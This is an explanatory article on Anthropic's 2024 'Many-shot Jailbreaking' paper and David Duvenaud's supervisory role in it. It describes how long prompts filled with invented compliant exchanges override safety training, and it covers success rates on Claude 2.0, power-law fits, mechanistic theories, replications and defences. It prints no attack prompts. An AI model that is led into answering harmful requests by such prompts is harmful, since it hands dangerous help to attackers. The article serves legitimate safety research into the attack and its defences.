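# David Duvenaud and Anthropic's "Many-shot Jailbreaking" Paper

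## The paper and Duvenaud's part in it

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, describes a weakness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the paper on 2 April 2024. The authors showed that someone can get a model to answer a harmful request by placing it at the end of a very long prompt, after hundreds of invented exchanges in which an AI assistant readily answers such requests. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the method failed completely with five invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256. In between, its effectiveness grew along a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Researchers can therefore forecast from short prompts how long a prompt would have to be to succeed.

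David Duvenaud, an associate professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto, is listed last among the paper's 34 authors. According to his CV, he worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024 as team lead for Alignment Evaluations, with a team of five. AI safety was something of a change of subject for him, since most of his earlier papers are about probabilistic models and the mathematics of neural networks. One of them, on neural ordinary differential equations, won a best paper award in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

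### Context windows, safety training and shots

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text it has been given. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. In a conversation, everything the model uses apart from what it learned in training must fit in this window, including the user's question, any attached documents, and the earlier messages.

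These windows grew quickly. At the start of 2023 a window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's public summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Fifteen months later some models could take in 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Anil and colleagues cite a higher figure, 10 million, from Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model. Developers wanted long windows so that users could ask questions about a whole book or a large body of code, but attackers can use the extra room too. The longest prompts in Anthropic's experiments ran to about 70,000 tokens, more than seventeen times the capacity of the early-2023 window.

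A model first learns language by predicting enormous quantities of text, and nothing at that stage particularly inclines it to refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by training it further on chosen material. They may have it imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it write its own answers and reward the ones that a scoring system rates highly (reinforcement learning). Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It leaves much of the model's underlying knowledge in place, so that knowledge can still be extracted. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

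Models can also learn from examples in the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user types a few English words, each with its French equivalent, and ends with the word "night", a capable model will continue with "nuit", although nobody told it to translate. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it learned is gone when the prompt is gone. Each example, a question with its answer placed before the real question, is called a shot. More shots usually improve performance, which is convenient for many ordinary tasks.

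Many-shot jailbreaking misuses the same ability. Every shot shows an assistant complying with a harmful request, so the pattern for the model to pick up is compliance. Anthropic describes the technique as a special case of in-context learning, which helps explain why the prompt's length matters so much. The developer finishes safety training before the user writes the prompt, but the user can keep adding examples until the context window is full.

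Anil and colleagues compare many-shot jailbreaking with fine-tuning. Researchers already had evidence that customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes can undo its safety training, sometimes without meaning to. Fine-tuning requires data, computing time and a developer willing to offer it as a service. Putting examples in a prompt is simpler and cheaper, and on the paper's evidence it is enough to overcome safety training.

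### The short version was already known

The basic trick predates 2024. The conference version of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* credits Rao and colleagues (2023) with proposing a version that uses only a few examples, under the name "Few-Shot Hacking". Wei and colleagues (2023) studied it as the "In-Context Attack" and found that the examples could work even when they dealt with a different subject from the final request. Anthropic's team later extended this result.

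Anthropic's summary explains that a safety-trained model will probably still refuse if the prompt contains only one or a handful of invented exchanges. A developer who tested a model only at that length could reasonably have concluded that safety training had solved the problem. In their analysis, Anil and colleagues find that the standard mix of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is sufficient against the short version of the attack but fails against the long one. They chose the term "many-shot" to distinguish the long version because "few-shot" had come to suggest short prompts.

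The paper's contribution is therefore to lengthen the attack and measure the effect. The conference version describes the attack as a "fruit-fly" for long-context vulnerabilities, after the insect that geneticists breed because it is simple and quick to study. Because the attack consists only of repeated examples, it has one obvious variable, the number of shots, which experimenters can change while recording the results.

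At about the same time, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave models far more examples than usual on harmless tasks, and found that the gains often start to tail off only after a very large number. Anil and colleagues note that neither group examined the mathematical form of the improvement. The few-shot attack had already been published and models with long context windows were available, so someone else would probably have discovered many-shot jailbreaking soon. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for publishing.

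### What the authorship record shows

A footnote on the first page of the April 2024 version credits the last three authors, Ethan Perez, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, with "Equal advising". Most of the 34 authors worked at Anthropic. Cem Anil, Grosse and Duvenaud also listed affiliations with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute of which Duvenaud is a founding member.

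In machine learning, as in most laboratory sciences, author order indicates each person's role. The first author has usually done the most work. The last is usually the senior person who supervised it, often the head of the group, so last place does not suggest the smallest contribution. Those in between have narrower roles. Rylan Schaeffer, thirteenth on the April list, writes on a personal website, "I am very much a middle author." In the same piece, *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, Schaeffer reports having run evaluations on open models and helped Anil respond to reviewers.

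Author order follows custom and can mislead. Anil's doctoral supervisors at Toronto were Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton, not Duvenaud, although readers often guess that a paper's first author was the last author's student. The "equal advising" note also means that the order of the three advisers doesn't rank them.

Anil and colleagues included a statement of contributions in the April version, so readers don't have to rely on the order of names. It describes the work of 23 of the 34 authors, some in only a few words. Anil's entry is by far the largest. Anil "conceived and led this project", worked out the scaling laws (the power laws that relate the number of shots to the attack's success), ran the core experiments on the attack and on defences against it, and wrote the paper.

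Duvenaud shares his main entry in the statement with Grosse. The two "oversaw this project" and provided "detailed guidance on directions, experiments and presentation". Duvenaud also helped to write the paper and to develop a mechanistic explanation for the power laws, an account of what inside the network could produce them. Grosse articulated the main scientific arguments and developed what the authors call the theory of impact, the case for why this line of research is worth doing. An appendix to the conference version includes such a case, which is that long context windows enable risks that were impractical or absent at shorter lengths. One example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which drifted into strange behaviour in long conversations before the company restricted their length.

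Perez is credited mostly for early work. He was "critical in launching this project", helped get the first positive results and the first replication on other companies' models, and also gave guidance on directions and experiments. Jared Kaplan and Samuel Bowman, who also appear near the end of the author list but without asterisks, helped advise the project and regularly reviewed the experiments and the paper. Compared with them, Duvenaud and Grosse seem to have supervised the project closely.

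The statement does not credit Duvenaud with the idea for the attack or with running any of the experiments, so it would be a mistake to call many-shot jailbreaking his discovery. It does say he "helped develop" the theory, but others worked on that too. Joshua Batson developed the toy model that the team used to study the power laws, and Joe Benton worked on their theoretical analysis. The published record doesn't show which of the theoretical ideas were Duvenaud's.

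The paper appeared again later in 2024, in the NeurIPS proceedings. Duvenaud is still the last author in that version. Nina Panickssery, listed as Nina Rimsky in the April version, moved from seventh to third, and the first page no longer has the note about equal advising.

### Duvenaud's post at Anthropic and his own remarks

The job that brought Duvenaud to Anthropic was mostly about something other than jailbreaking. He describes his team's task as designing and building evaluations to meet the company's commitments on "evaluation integrity" under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling the risks of more powerful models. He told the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *Safeguarding the future*, that the team wanted evidence that the models themselves could not have disrupted the tests. A jailbreak is a different problem, in which a person works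 against the model's training.

Duvenaud evidently did the two kinds of work side by side. According to his biography on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he spent a sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023–2024 leading the evaluations team "as well as research projects on jailbreaks and sabotage". The biography does not name the many-shot paper, but that is the only title about jailbreaks among the preprints and refereed papers on his CV, so it is almost certainly one of the projects meant. "Leading" fits a little awkwardly with the paper's contributions statement, according to which Anil led the work. The word probably refers to advising here. Where the two sources differ, the statement deserves more weight because it is far more specific and the team published it with the paper.

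No statement by Duvenaud about the paper has turned up in his talks, interviews or web pages. His homepage lists it among his selected papers, with the abstract and a few links but no comment. His short talk about his Anthropic team, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, covers tests for sabotage by AI models and does not discuss jailbreaking. The University of Toronto's *Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025) announced his 15 October 2025 lecture on his Anthropic research with an abstract that does not discuss jailbreaking either. More recently he has spoken mainly about the gradual loss of human influence to AI, the subject of his interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast.

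The paper's judgements, including those about how serious the weakness is and how hard it will be to fix, are the joint work of 34 people. No separate comment from Duvenaud is on hand, though he may well have made one in a social media post or in answer to a question after a lecture.

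## What the experiments measured

In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues gave a model the same test questions repeatedly, placing more shots before the questions each time, and recorded how its answers changed. They used three sets of questions.

The most serious set consists of requests that a model ought to refuse. Esin Durmus, the paper's second author, developed it from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which list what customers may not do with the companies' models. An in-house model without safety training wrote about 2,500 questions in each of four categories, 10,000 in all, and the team checked 200 from each category by hand. The published results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. (One list in the appendix has "abusive or fraudulent content" in place of discrimination, and the authors don't explain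 the difference.)

Another set contains yes-or-no questions that test for malevolent personality traits, mainly psychopathy but also others such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. The last set contains 568 harmless questions, and a model fails one by insulting the person who asked it. Only the first set contains requests for dangerous help. Answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy harms nobody by itself, but one-word answers are easy to score and compare between models.

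The team ran most of the tests on Claude 2.0. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B only on the personality questions. The evidence that the attack works on several companies' models therefore comes from yes-or-no answers, not from requests for dangerous help. The team did not test Google's models because Google did not let outsiders read the probabilities needed for one of the team's two measures.

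### Success rate and negative log-likelihood

The simpler measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions that the model answers instead of refusing. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself to sort refusals from harmful answers, prompting it with about a dozen labelled examples. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

The other measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer written in advance, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. The experimenters average the NLL over many questions and many selections of shots. A lower NLL means the harmful answer is more likely.

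NLL is useful because it registers changes while success is still rare. If extra shots raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a test of a few hundred questions would probably show a success rate of 0% both before and after. The NLL would fall from 9.2 to 6.9, which is easy to detect.

Measuring negative log-likelihood (NLL) also helps explain why success can seem to arrive suddenly. Halving an answer's NLL takes the square root of its probability, so with repeated halving, a probability of 0.01% rises to 1%, 10%, about 32%, and then 56%. The NLL falls by the same proportion at every step, but the success rate stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply.

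NLL has the drawback of scoring only one particular answer. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, but a request for instructions has countless possible harmful answers. Any exact wording is extremely improbable, so the NLLs on the harmful requests ran to several hundred. A falling NLL shows that the model is becoming more likely to give answers of that kind, but it does not give the probability that the model will produce one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, therefore treat NLL as a "proxy" for the probability of misbehaviour.

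### Results on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues give these success rates for the harmful requests:

| Number of shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.39% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
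| Violent or hateful | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

With up to 8 shots, Claude 2.0 refused nearly everything, and the few successes are too rare to mean much because the classifier was wrong about 2% of the time. In the deception category, the attack's success rate rose to 18.36% at 32 shots, 51.17% at 128 and 72.66% at 205. Violent or hateful requests succeeded least often, and the model still refused about 61% of them at 205 shots.

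The authors saw no plateau in these results. Success in the discrimination category rises only three points between 128 and 205 shots, but so small a slowdown could be chance. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each is based on 256 questions. With that many, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The rise from almost zero to between 39% and 73% is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the categories at any one length is less certain. The team used the same final questions at every length, so the rise can't come from easier questions in the longer prompts.

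The attack needed fewer shots to work on Claude 2.0 in the other two sets. It took around 8 shots to get insults more than half the time, and 256 to get them more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, all five models came close to 100% beyond 128 shots. The paper's summary claim that the attack works "consistently" at 256 shots fits these two sets better than the harmful requests, where many refusals remained at 205 shots, the highest number tabulated.

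### The fitted law

Success rates describe what happened at the lengths that the team tried. To predict what would happen at other lengths, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula to the NLL:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of shots. *C*, which the authors call the intercept, sets the height of the curve, and a larger *C* means the harmful answer is less likely to begin with. The exponent *α* is the slope, which determines how fast added shots make the answer more likely. *K* is the floor that the NLL approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is above zero, no number of shots will make the harmful answer certain.

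When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, so a power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the NLL by the same factor, 2^(−α). If *α* were 0.5, for example, four times as many shots would halve the NLL. Extending the line from short prompts gives the forecasts for longer ones.

The formula fit the results on all three test sets. On the psychopathy questions, all five models followed it once the prompt held enough shots, though some did not with fewer shots. On Claude 2.0, the slopes were similar for the four categories of harmful request.

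The formula's predicted NLL becomes infinite as *n* approaches zero. Co-author Sandipan Kundu developed a "bounded" version, NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, in which the extra constant *n_c* keeps the value finite with no shots. It fits short prompts better, but the authors acknowledge that this may be simply because it has one more constant to adjust.

The team also tested harmless tasks. They gave the base model of Claude 2.0, before fine-tuning, increasing numbers of examples from six standard datasets, which cover subjects such as trivia, logical reasoning and common sense. The NLL of the correct answers again fell along power laws. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have the same mechanism, and "Many-shot Jailbreaking" supports it with a toy model that produces similar curves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because different processes can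 produce power laws. If the mechanism is the same, it may be hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

### Larger models and unfamiliar topics

Anil and colleagues also compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled only from "tiny" to "huge". The larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In Anthropic's public summary, Anil and colleagues call this particularly concerning because larger models are potentially the most harmful. They suggest that larger models are better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, and that this ability also makes the attack more effective.

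In an appendix, the team fitted a different formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In this formula, the slope is the same for every model size, and larger models differ only in having a lower floor. The formula worked well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether size affects the slope therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the formula. The finding about harmful behaviour still holds for the models tested, but it is not a general law about large models.

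Someone who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have examples of it to put in the prompt, so the team tested whether shots on other topics would work. They asked Claude 2.0 questions from the deception category. The attack failed when all the shots came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with deception examples.

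Only the varied examples carried over to an unseen topic, but that topic, deception, was a favourable case. In a fuller test of all four categories, leaving the target topic out of the examples reduced success in most of them, though success still rose with every increase in the number of shots. The authors speculate that a sufficiently long and varied prompt could act as a "universal" jailbreak, but they did not produce one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent benefit from variety in newer Llama and Qwen models. They also found that success rates rose and fell with prompt length instead of climbing steadily.

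### The HarmBench check

Because the main test sets were Anthropic's own, Anil and colleagues also tried the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark that lets researchers compare jailbreaks on the same harmful requests. They ran its 200 standard requests on Claude 2.0, which was among the most resistant models that HarmBench's creators had tested. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The best earlier method listed for that model, an automated technique called PAIR, had succeeded 2% of the time, and direct requests had never worked.

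The two figures come from different judges. HarmBench's creators used their own classifier, and Anthropic's team used GPT-4. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample of answers, and where they disagreed, HarmBench's classifier was usually the one that labeled the answer harmful. GPT-4 was therefore less likely to count an attack as successful, so the change probably made the new attack look slightly weaker. Even considerable disagreement about scoring would not eliminate a gap between 31% and 2%.

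"Many-shot Jailbreaking" calls this an "independent replication", which could mislead because a separate part of the same team did the work, not an outside group. They used separate code and made some different choices. According to the contributions statement, the work was led by Rajashree Agrawal, who was affiliated with Constellation rather than Anthropic but is also one of the paper's authors. The replication makes it unlikely that a programming error or a peculiarity of the original questions explains the result.

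### Limits of the evidence

The experiments ran on proprietary code, data and models, so outsiders could not repeat most of them exactly. On the required NeurIPS checklist, Anil and colleagues answer "No" to questions about reproducibility, open access to data and code, and error bars. They argue that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on many datasets is more useful than measuring one dataset precisely. That is reasonable for the main claim, because the rise is large and appears often. It is less satisfactory for claims about slopes, because the reader has to judge by eye whether two lines are parallel.

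The basic attack also required access to a model through its API, the interface that programmers use. Consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history as the experiments did, so the success rates do not describe what an ordinary user of those products could have achieved. All five models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages cannot be applied to current models.

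Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used up to 48 shots, about as many as would fit in their 8,192-token window, and reported confidence intervals for the slopes. With the longest prompts, the model gave inappropriate answers to 96% or 97% of the questions in the insults set, depending on which of two AI judges scored them, and to between 21% and 46% of the requests in three harmful-request sets. The replication extends the result to a newer model and to data from other sources, but it isn't fully independent, because Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper.

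Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), a Stanford University group that shared no authors with the original paper, tested the power law in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They fitted it to results from seven Gemma and Llama models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on a mixture of reasoning, personality and HarmBench questions. The power law fitted reasonably well, but so did three rival curves. Its average error was 0.168, against 0.160 for the best of them, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The data confirm that the probability of the demonstrated behaviour rises smoothly and predictably with more shots, but they do not show that a power law is the only correct description.

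The choice of curve matters more for forecasting. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The error was 0.049 for their own formula, 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law. The bounded version had fitted the complete data about as well as the others, so a good fit to existing results does not guarantee a good forecast.

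Success may also level off at fewer shots on other models than on Claude 2.0. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* found no plateau at 205 shots, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which used up to 256 shots on HarmBench, found that the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose sharply between 8 and 32 shots and then leveled off. The same paper points out that after hundreds of harmful examples, a degraded model may repeat material from the prompt without answering the question, and some judges will count this as a success.

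## Why the effect might follow a power law

The fitted power law describes how a harmful answer becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer, but it doesn't explain why. An appendix to the conference version of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* offers an explanation based on a toy model, a network simple enough to analyse on paper. Anil and colleagues credit Joshua Batson with the toy model, Joe Benton with theoretical analysis, and Duvenaud with helping to develop the explanation. It is more a sketch than a finished theory, since the appendix runs to about two pages and two of its citations are still placeholders.

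### Averaging the shots

Large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one.

The appendix illustrates the toy model with a harmless prompt that pairs things with their colours (banana and yellow, grass and green, blood and red) and ends with "sky". The network handles it in three stages:

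1. The early layers gather the information in each shot at the shot's last token, such as "yellow".
2. In a middle layer, one attention head gives equal weight to all these last tokens and passes their average to the final question.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the question and produce an answer. The shots affect the answer only through the average.

Anil and colleagues describe this as a simplification of findings by Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023), who studied how models condense around ten examples into a single internal vector (a list of numbers) that represents the task. The toy model assumes that models do the same with hundreds of examples.

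Let v_i be the vector that the head reads from shot *i*. With *n* shots, its output is h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n. If the shots are a random selection from a large pool, h_n will be close to *v*, the mean of the whole pool. By the central limit theorem, the error h_n − *v* is roughly normally distributed, with variance proportional to 1/n.

The next step is to get from these misses to the success rate. Let *f* be the probability that the later layers produce the harmful answer, given the head's output. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. Treating the vectors as single numbers for simplicity:

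f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + slope × (h_n − v) + ½ × curvature × (h_n − v)²

Now average over many random selections of shots. The slope term disappears because the misses above and below *v* cancel out. The squared term can't cancel, and its average is the variance, which is proportional to 1/n. This leaves:

expected success rate ≈ f(v) + A/n

The constant *A* depends on the curvature of *f* and on how much the shots differ. (The appendix leaves out the usual factor of ½, which affects *A* but not the power of *n*.) More shots raise the success rate if *A* is negative, which happens when *f* curves downwards around *v*, as it would near a peak.

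Suppose, with invented numbers, that the success rate approaches 80% in the long run and is 60% at 10 shots, a gap of 20 percentage points. At 100 shots the gap would be 2 points and the success rate 78%. The NLL's distance from its own floor would also fall roughly tenfold, from 0.288 to 0.025. The toy model therefore gives α = 1 in the fitted law, NLL = C·n^(−α) + K.

The head's output is *v* on average whether the prompt has one shot or a hundred, so extra shots make the push towards compliance more consistent but not stronger.

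The appendix also gives a second way to get the same exponent, in which the push does grow. Every prompt begins with a special start token, and the head always gives it some attention. If the start token gets *w* times as much attention as a single shot, its share of the total is w/(n + w), which for w = 1 is about 9% at 10 shots and 1% at 100. As this share shrinks, the head's output approaches *v*, and the remaining distance is again roughly proportional to 1/n.

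### Comparing the toy model with the results

The main problem with this explanation is that both routes give α = 1 for every model and task, whereas Anil and colleagues found slopes that varied with model size. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports exponents that vary across simpler tasks, with 0.98 for linear regression, which is very close to the toy model's value, 0.51 for a sparse version in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees.

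The curves for harmful requests look much too shallow. From 1 to 64 shots, the plotted NLLs for Claude 2.0 stay between roughly 400 and 560. If the floor *K* were zero, even a curve that fell from the top of this range to the bottom would have an exponent of only about 0.08.

A high floor could explain the shallow slope. It is plausible here because any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, even when the model is certain to comply. With α = 1, a fall from 560 to 400 would imply a floor of about 397. But almost 90% of that fall would occur within the first 8 shots, and Claude 2.0 still refused nearly everything at 8 shots. This comparison isn't decisive, because NLL and success rate measure different things. The Taylor expansion is also reliable only when *n* is large, and 64 shots may be too few.

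Anil and colleagues say that the two mechanisms produce power laws "resembling those observed empirically" and leave testing to future work. The curves have the same general form, but the appendix doesn't show that the exponents match.

### Separating shots from model size

Sandipan Kundu's alternative formulas describe the data without proposing a mechanism, but they change what a mechanism has to explain. In the bounded power law, NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, the constant *n_c* sets where the power law begins. The curve is nearly flat when there are far fewer shots than *n_c*, and close to an ordinary power law when there are far more. The start token's share of attention, w/(n + w), happens to have this shape, with n_c = w and α = 1.

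The double scaling law, which fitted TruthfulQA and GSM8K but not the psychopathy questions, adds the model's number of parameters, *N*:

NLL = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term, including its exponent *α_n*, is the same for models of every size. The second term replaces the fixed floor and falls as models get larger. Beyond a certain point, therefore, extra shots cannot make up for a model's small size.

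Where the double law holds, a difference in floors can look like a difference in slopes. Suppose two models have NLLs of n^(−0.5) plus a floor, which is 0.5 for one model and 0.1 for the other. On logarithmic axes, straight lines through their NLLs at 1 and 64 shots would have slopes of about 0.21 and 0.38, although the true exponent is 0.5 for both. Differences in floors could explain some of the steepening that Anil and colleagues saw in larger models, but probably not all of it, because the formula failed on the psychopathy questions.

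Some theoretical work supports a floor that depends on model size. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. When the structure of the data changed from one prompt to the next, deeper networks did better even with unlimited context. In two simpler settings, depth helped only when the context was limited. Regression is very different from answering questions in English, but the result shows that model size can affect the floor for some tasks and not for others.

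### The attack as temporary fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the shots act like harmful fine-tuning while the model processes the prompt, but leave the stored weights unchanged.

They first recorded the activations, the numbers passing through the network, of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a fixed harmful request preceded by between 1 and 16 shots. They then plotted these on a map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of shots rose from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the request's activations moved progressively from mostly in the harmful region to the harmless side. The models seem gradually to stop representing the request as one to refuse.

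The theory comes from *Learning without training*, in which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that a prompt's effect on part of a transformer is equivalent to a small change in its weights. In a simplified linear case, that change is exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, on the examples in the prompt. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the weight-change result to later layers and more realistic components, though they checked it only on simple regression tasks.

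Chen and colleagues argue from this that *N* harmful shots move the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on those *N* examples would. Their argument, which they call a proof, relies on a first-order approximation that is accurate only for small changes, whereas a successful jailbreak is a large change in behaviour. Their formula also divides the combined update by *N*. The average of many similar updates doesn't grow with *N*, so the formula alone doesn't explain why 100 shots work better than 10. In the linear case that Dherin and colleagues solved, the updates add up instead. Chen and colleagues don't derive an exponent, so their account is compatible with a power law but doesn't predict one.

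### Bayesian accounts

Other theories treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. In the simplest version, the two hypotheses are that the prompt shows an assistant that refuses and that it shows one that complies. Safety training makes the second hypothesis very unlikely at first, and each shot is evidence for it.

Suppose the odds of compliance start at 1 to 1,000 and each shot is twice as likely under the compliance hypothesis. After 10 shots the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1. If training had made the starting odds 1 to 1,000,000, reaching even odds would take only 10 more shots. Arora and colleagues derived their scaling law from this kind of reasoning. Because a shot can be many tokens long and some shots are more informative than others, they added a fitted constant that adjusts how much evidence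 each shot provides. Under their law, the final gap still closes exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law. They don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, since other formulas fitted about as well.

On the Bayesian view, safety training stops short attacks but not long ones because it lowers the starting probability of compliance but leaves the model just as able to learn compliance from examples. Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Anil and colleagues cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a Bayesian model is capable of.

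Some kinds of training evidently do more than change the starting probability. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on small models, training on pairs of better and worse answers also changed what the models had learned about each task. Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning on examples of the attack, paired with appropriate replies, substantially flattened the slope.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) deals with the exponential problem by giving the accumulated evidence less weight as the prompt grows. In its model, the log odds of compliance are b + γ·n^(1−d), where *b* reflects the starting odds, *γ* the strength of the evidence, and *d* the discount. With no discount (d = 0), every shot counts equally. With b = −10, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, compliance becomes more likely than refusal beyond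 100 shots. Doubling the initial resistance to b = −20 raises that threshold to 400.

They tested the model on five sets of personality questions, using up to 128 shots. On Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The researchers also used activation steering, which adds vectors to the network's activations, to strengthen or weaken a personality trait. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, this shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount regardless of the number of shots. The correlation between predicted and observed tipping points was 0.97.

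These fits are impressive and make the model useful for forecasting, but it is weaker as an explanation of the power law. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier experiments had found power laws, and they estimated its size from the data. This leaves unexplained why a language model should give less weight to later evidence.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

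The most direct test is to measure the late part of the curve, preferably on yes-or-no questions, where the floor can be close to zero. Under the toy model, going from 100 to 200 shots halves the remaining gap. If the gap instead halves every 10 shots, as a simple Bayesian model might predict, it shrinks about a thousandfold over the same interval. Under Bigelow and colleagues' discounted version of the Bayesian model, the gap falls more slowly than that, but eventually faster than under any power law.

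Experimenters would need to examine questions individually, because averaging can change a curve's shape. Suppose the gaps for different questions start at the same size and close exponentially at different rates. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed distribution, the average gap follows the bounded power law exactly. The published power laws are averages over many questions, so the gap for each question could still be closing exponentially.

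A test on a harmless task could distinguish between the toy model's two routes. If all the colour examples in a prompt were identical, their average would have no random error, so a hundred copies would work no better than one under the first route. Extra copies would still help under the second route, because they would draw attention away from the start token. They would also help under the Bayesian accounts.

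Researchers could also measure the attention head's output directly. The first route implies that the output's mean stays the same while its scatter shrinks, and the second implies that the mean moves. The drift that Chen and colleagues observed looks more like a moving mean, but they measured the whole network's state, and later layers could turn a change in the head's scatter into a drift.

There is some evidence that the order of the shots matters, which it shouldn't under the toy model or a simple Bayesian one. In a test of their defence on Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues added one example of a refusal to a 32-shot attack. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle, so the model evidently didn't give all the examples equal weight. Kim and colleagues found that success depended more on the total length of the prompt than on the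 number of shots, which none of these accounts predicts in its basic form.

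## Defences, later tests and reception

Anil and colleagues used the fitted power law to judge defences. If a defence only raises the intercept, the attack still works with a long enough prompt. To protect a model at every prompt length, a defence has to bring the slope close to zero or raise the floor *K*.

### Fine-tuning in the original paper

The team first tested ordinary safety training by trying the attack on versions of a model from several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the intercept rose but the slope did not get flatter. Reinforcement learning can change how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, which might have shifted the curve by itself. The team checked this by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours those answers, and found an effect much too small to explain the rise.

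If *K* is zero and training multiplies *C* by *k*, an attack that used to need *n* shots now needs *m*, where kC·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α), so m = n·k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, doubling *C* means that the attacker needs four times as many shots. A prompt of 70,000 tokens, about the longest in the experiments, would have to grow to 280,000, which is too long for a 100,000-token window but fits in one of 1,000,000. The increase is larger when the slope is shallower. At α = 0.25, doubling *C* means that the attacker would need sixteen times as many shots.

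Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They doubt that this protection will last, because other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, which reduces the number of examples an attacker needs.

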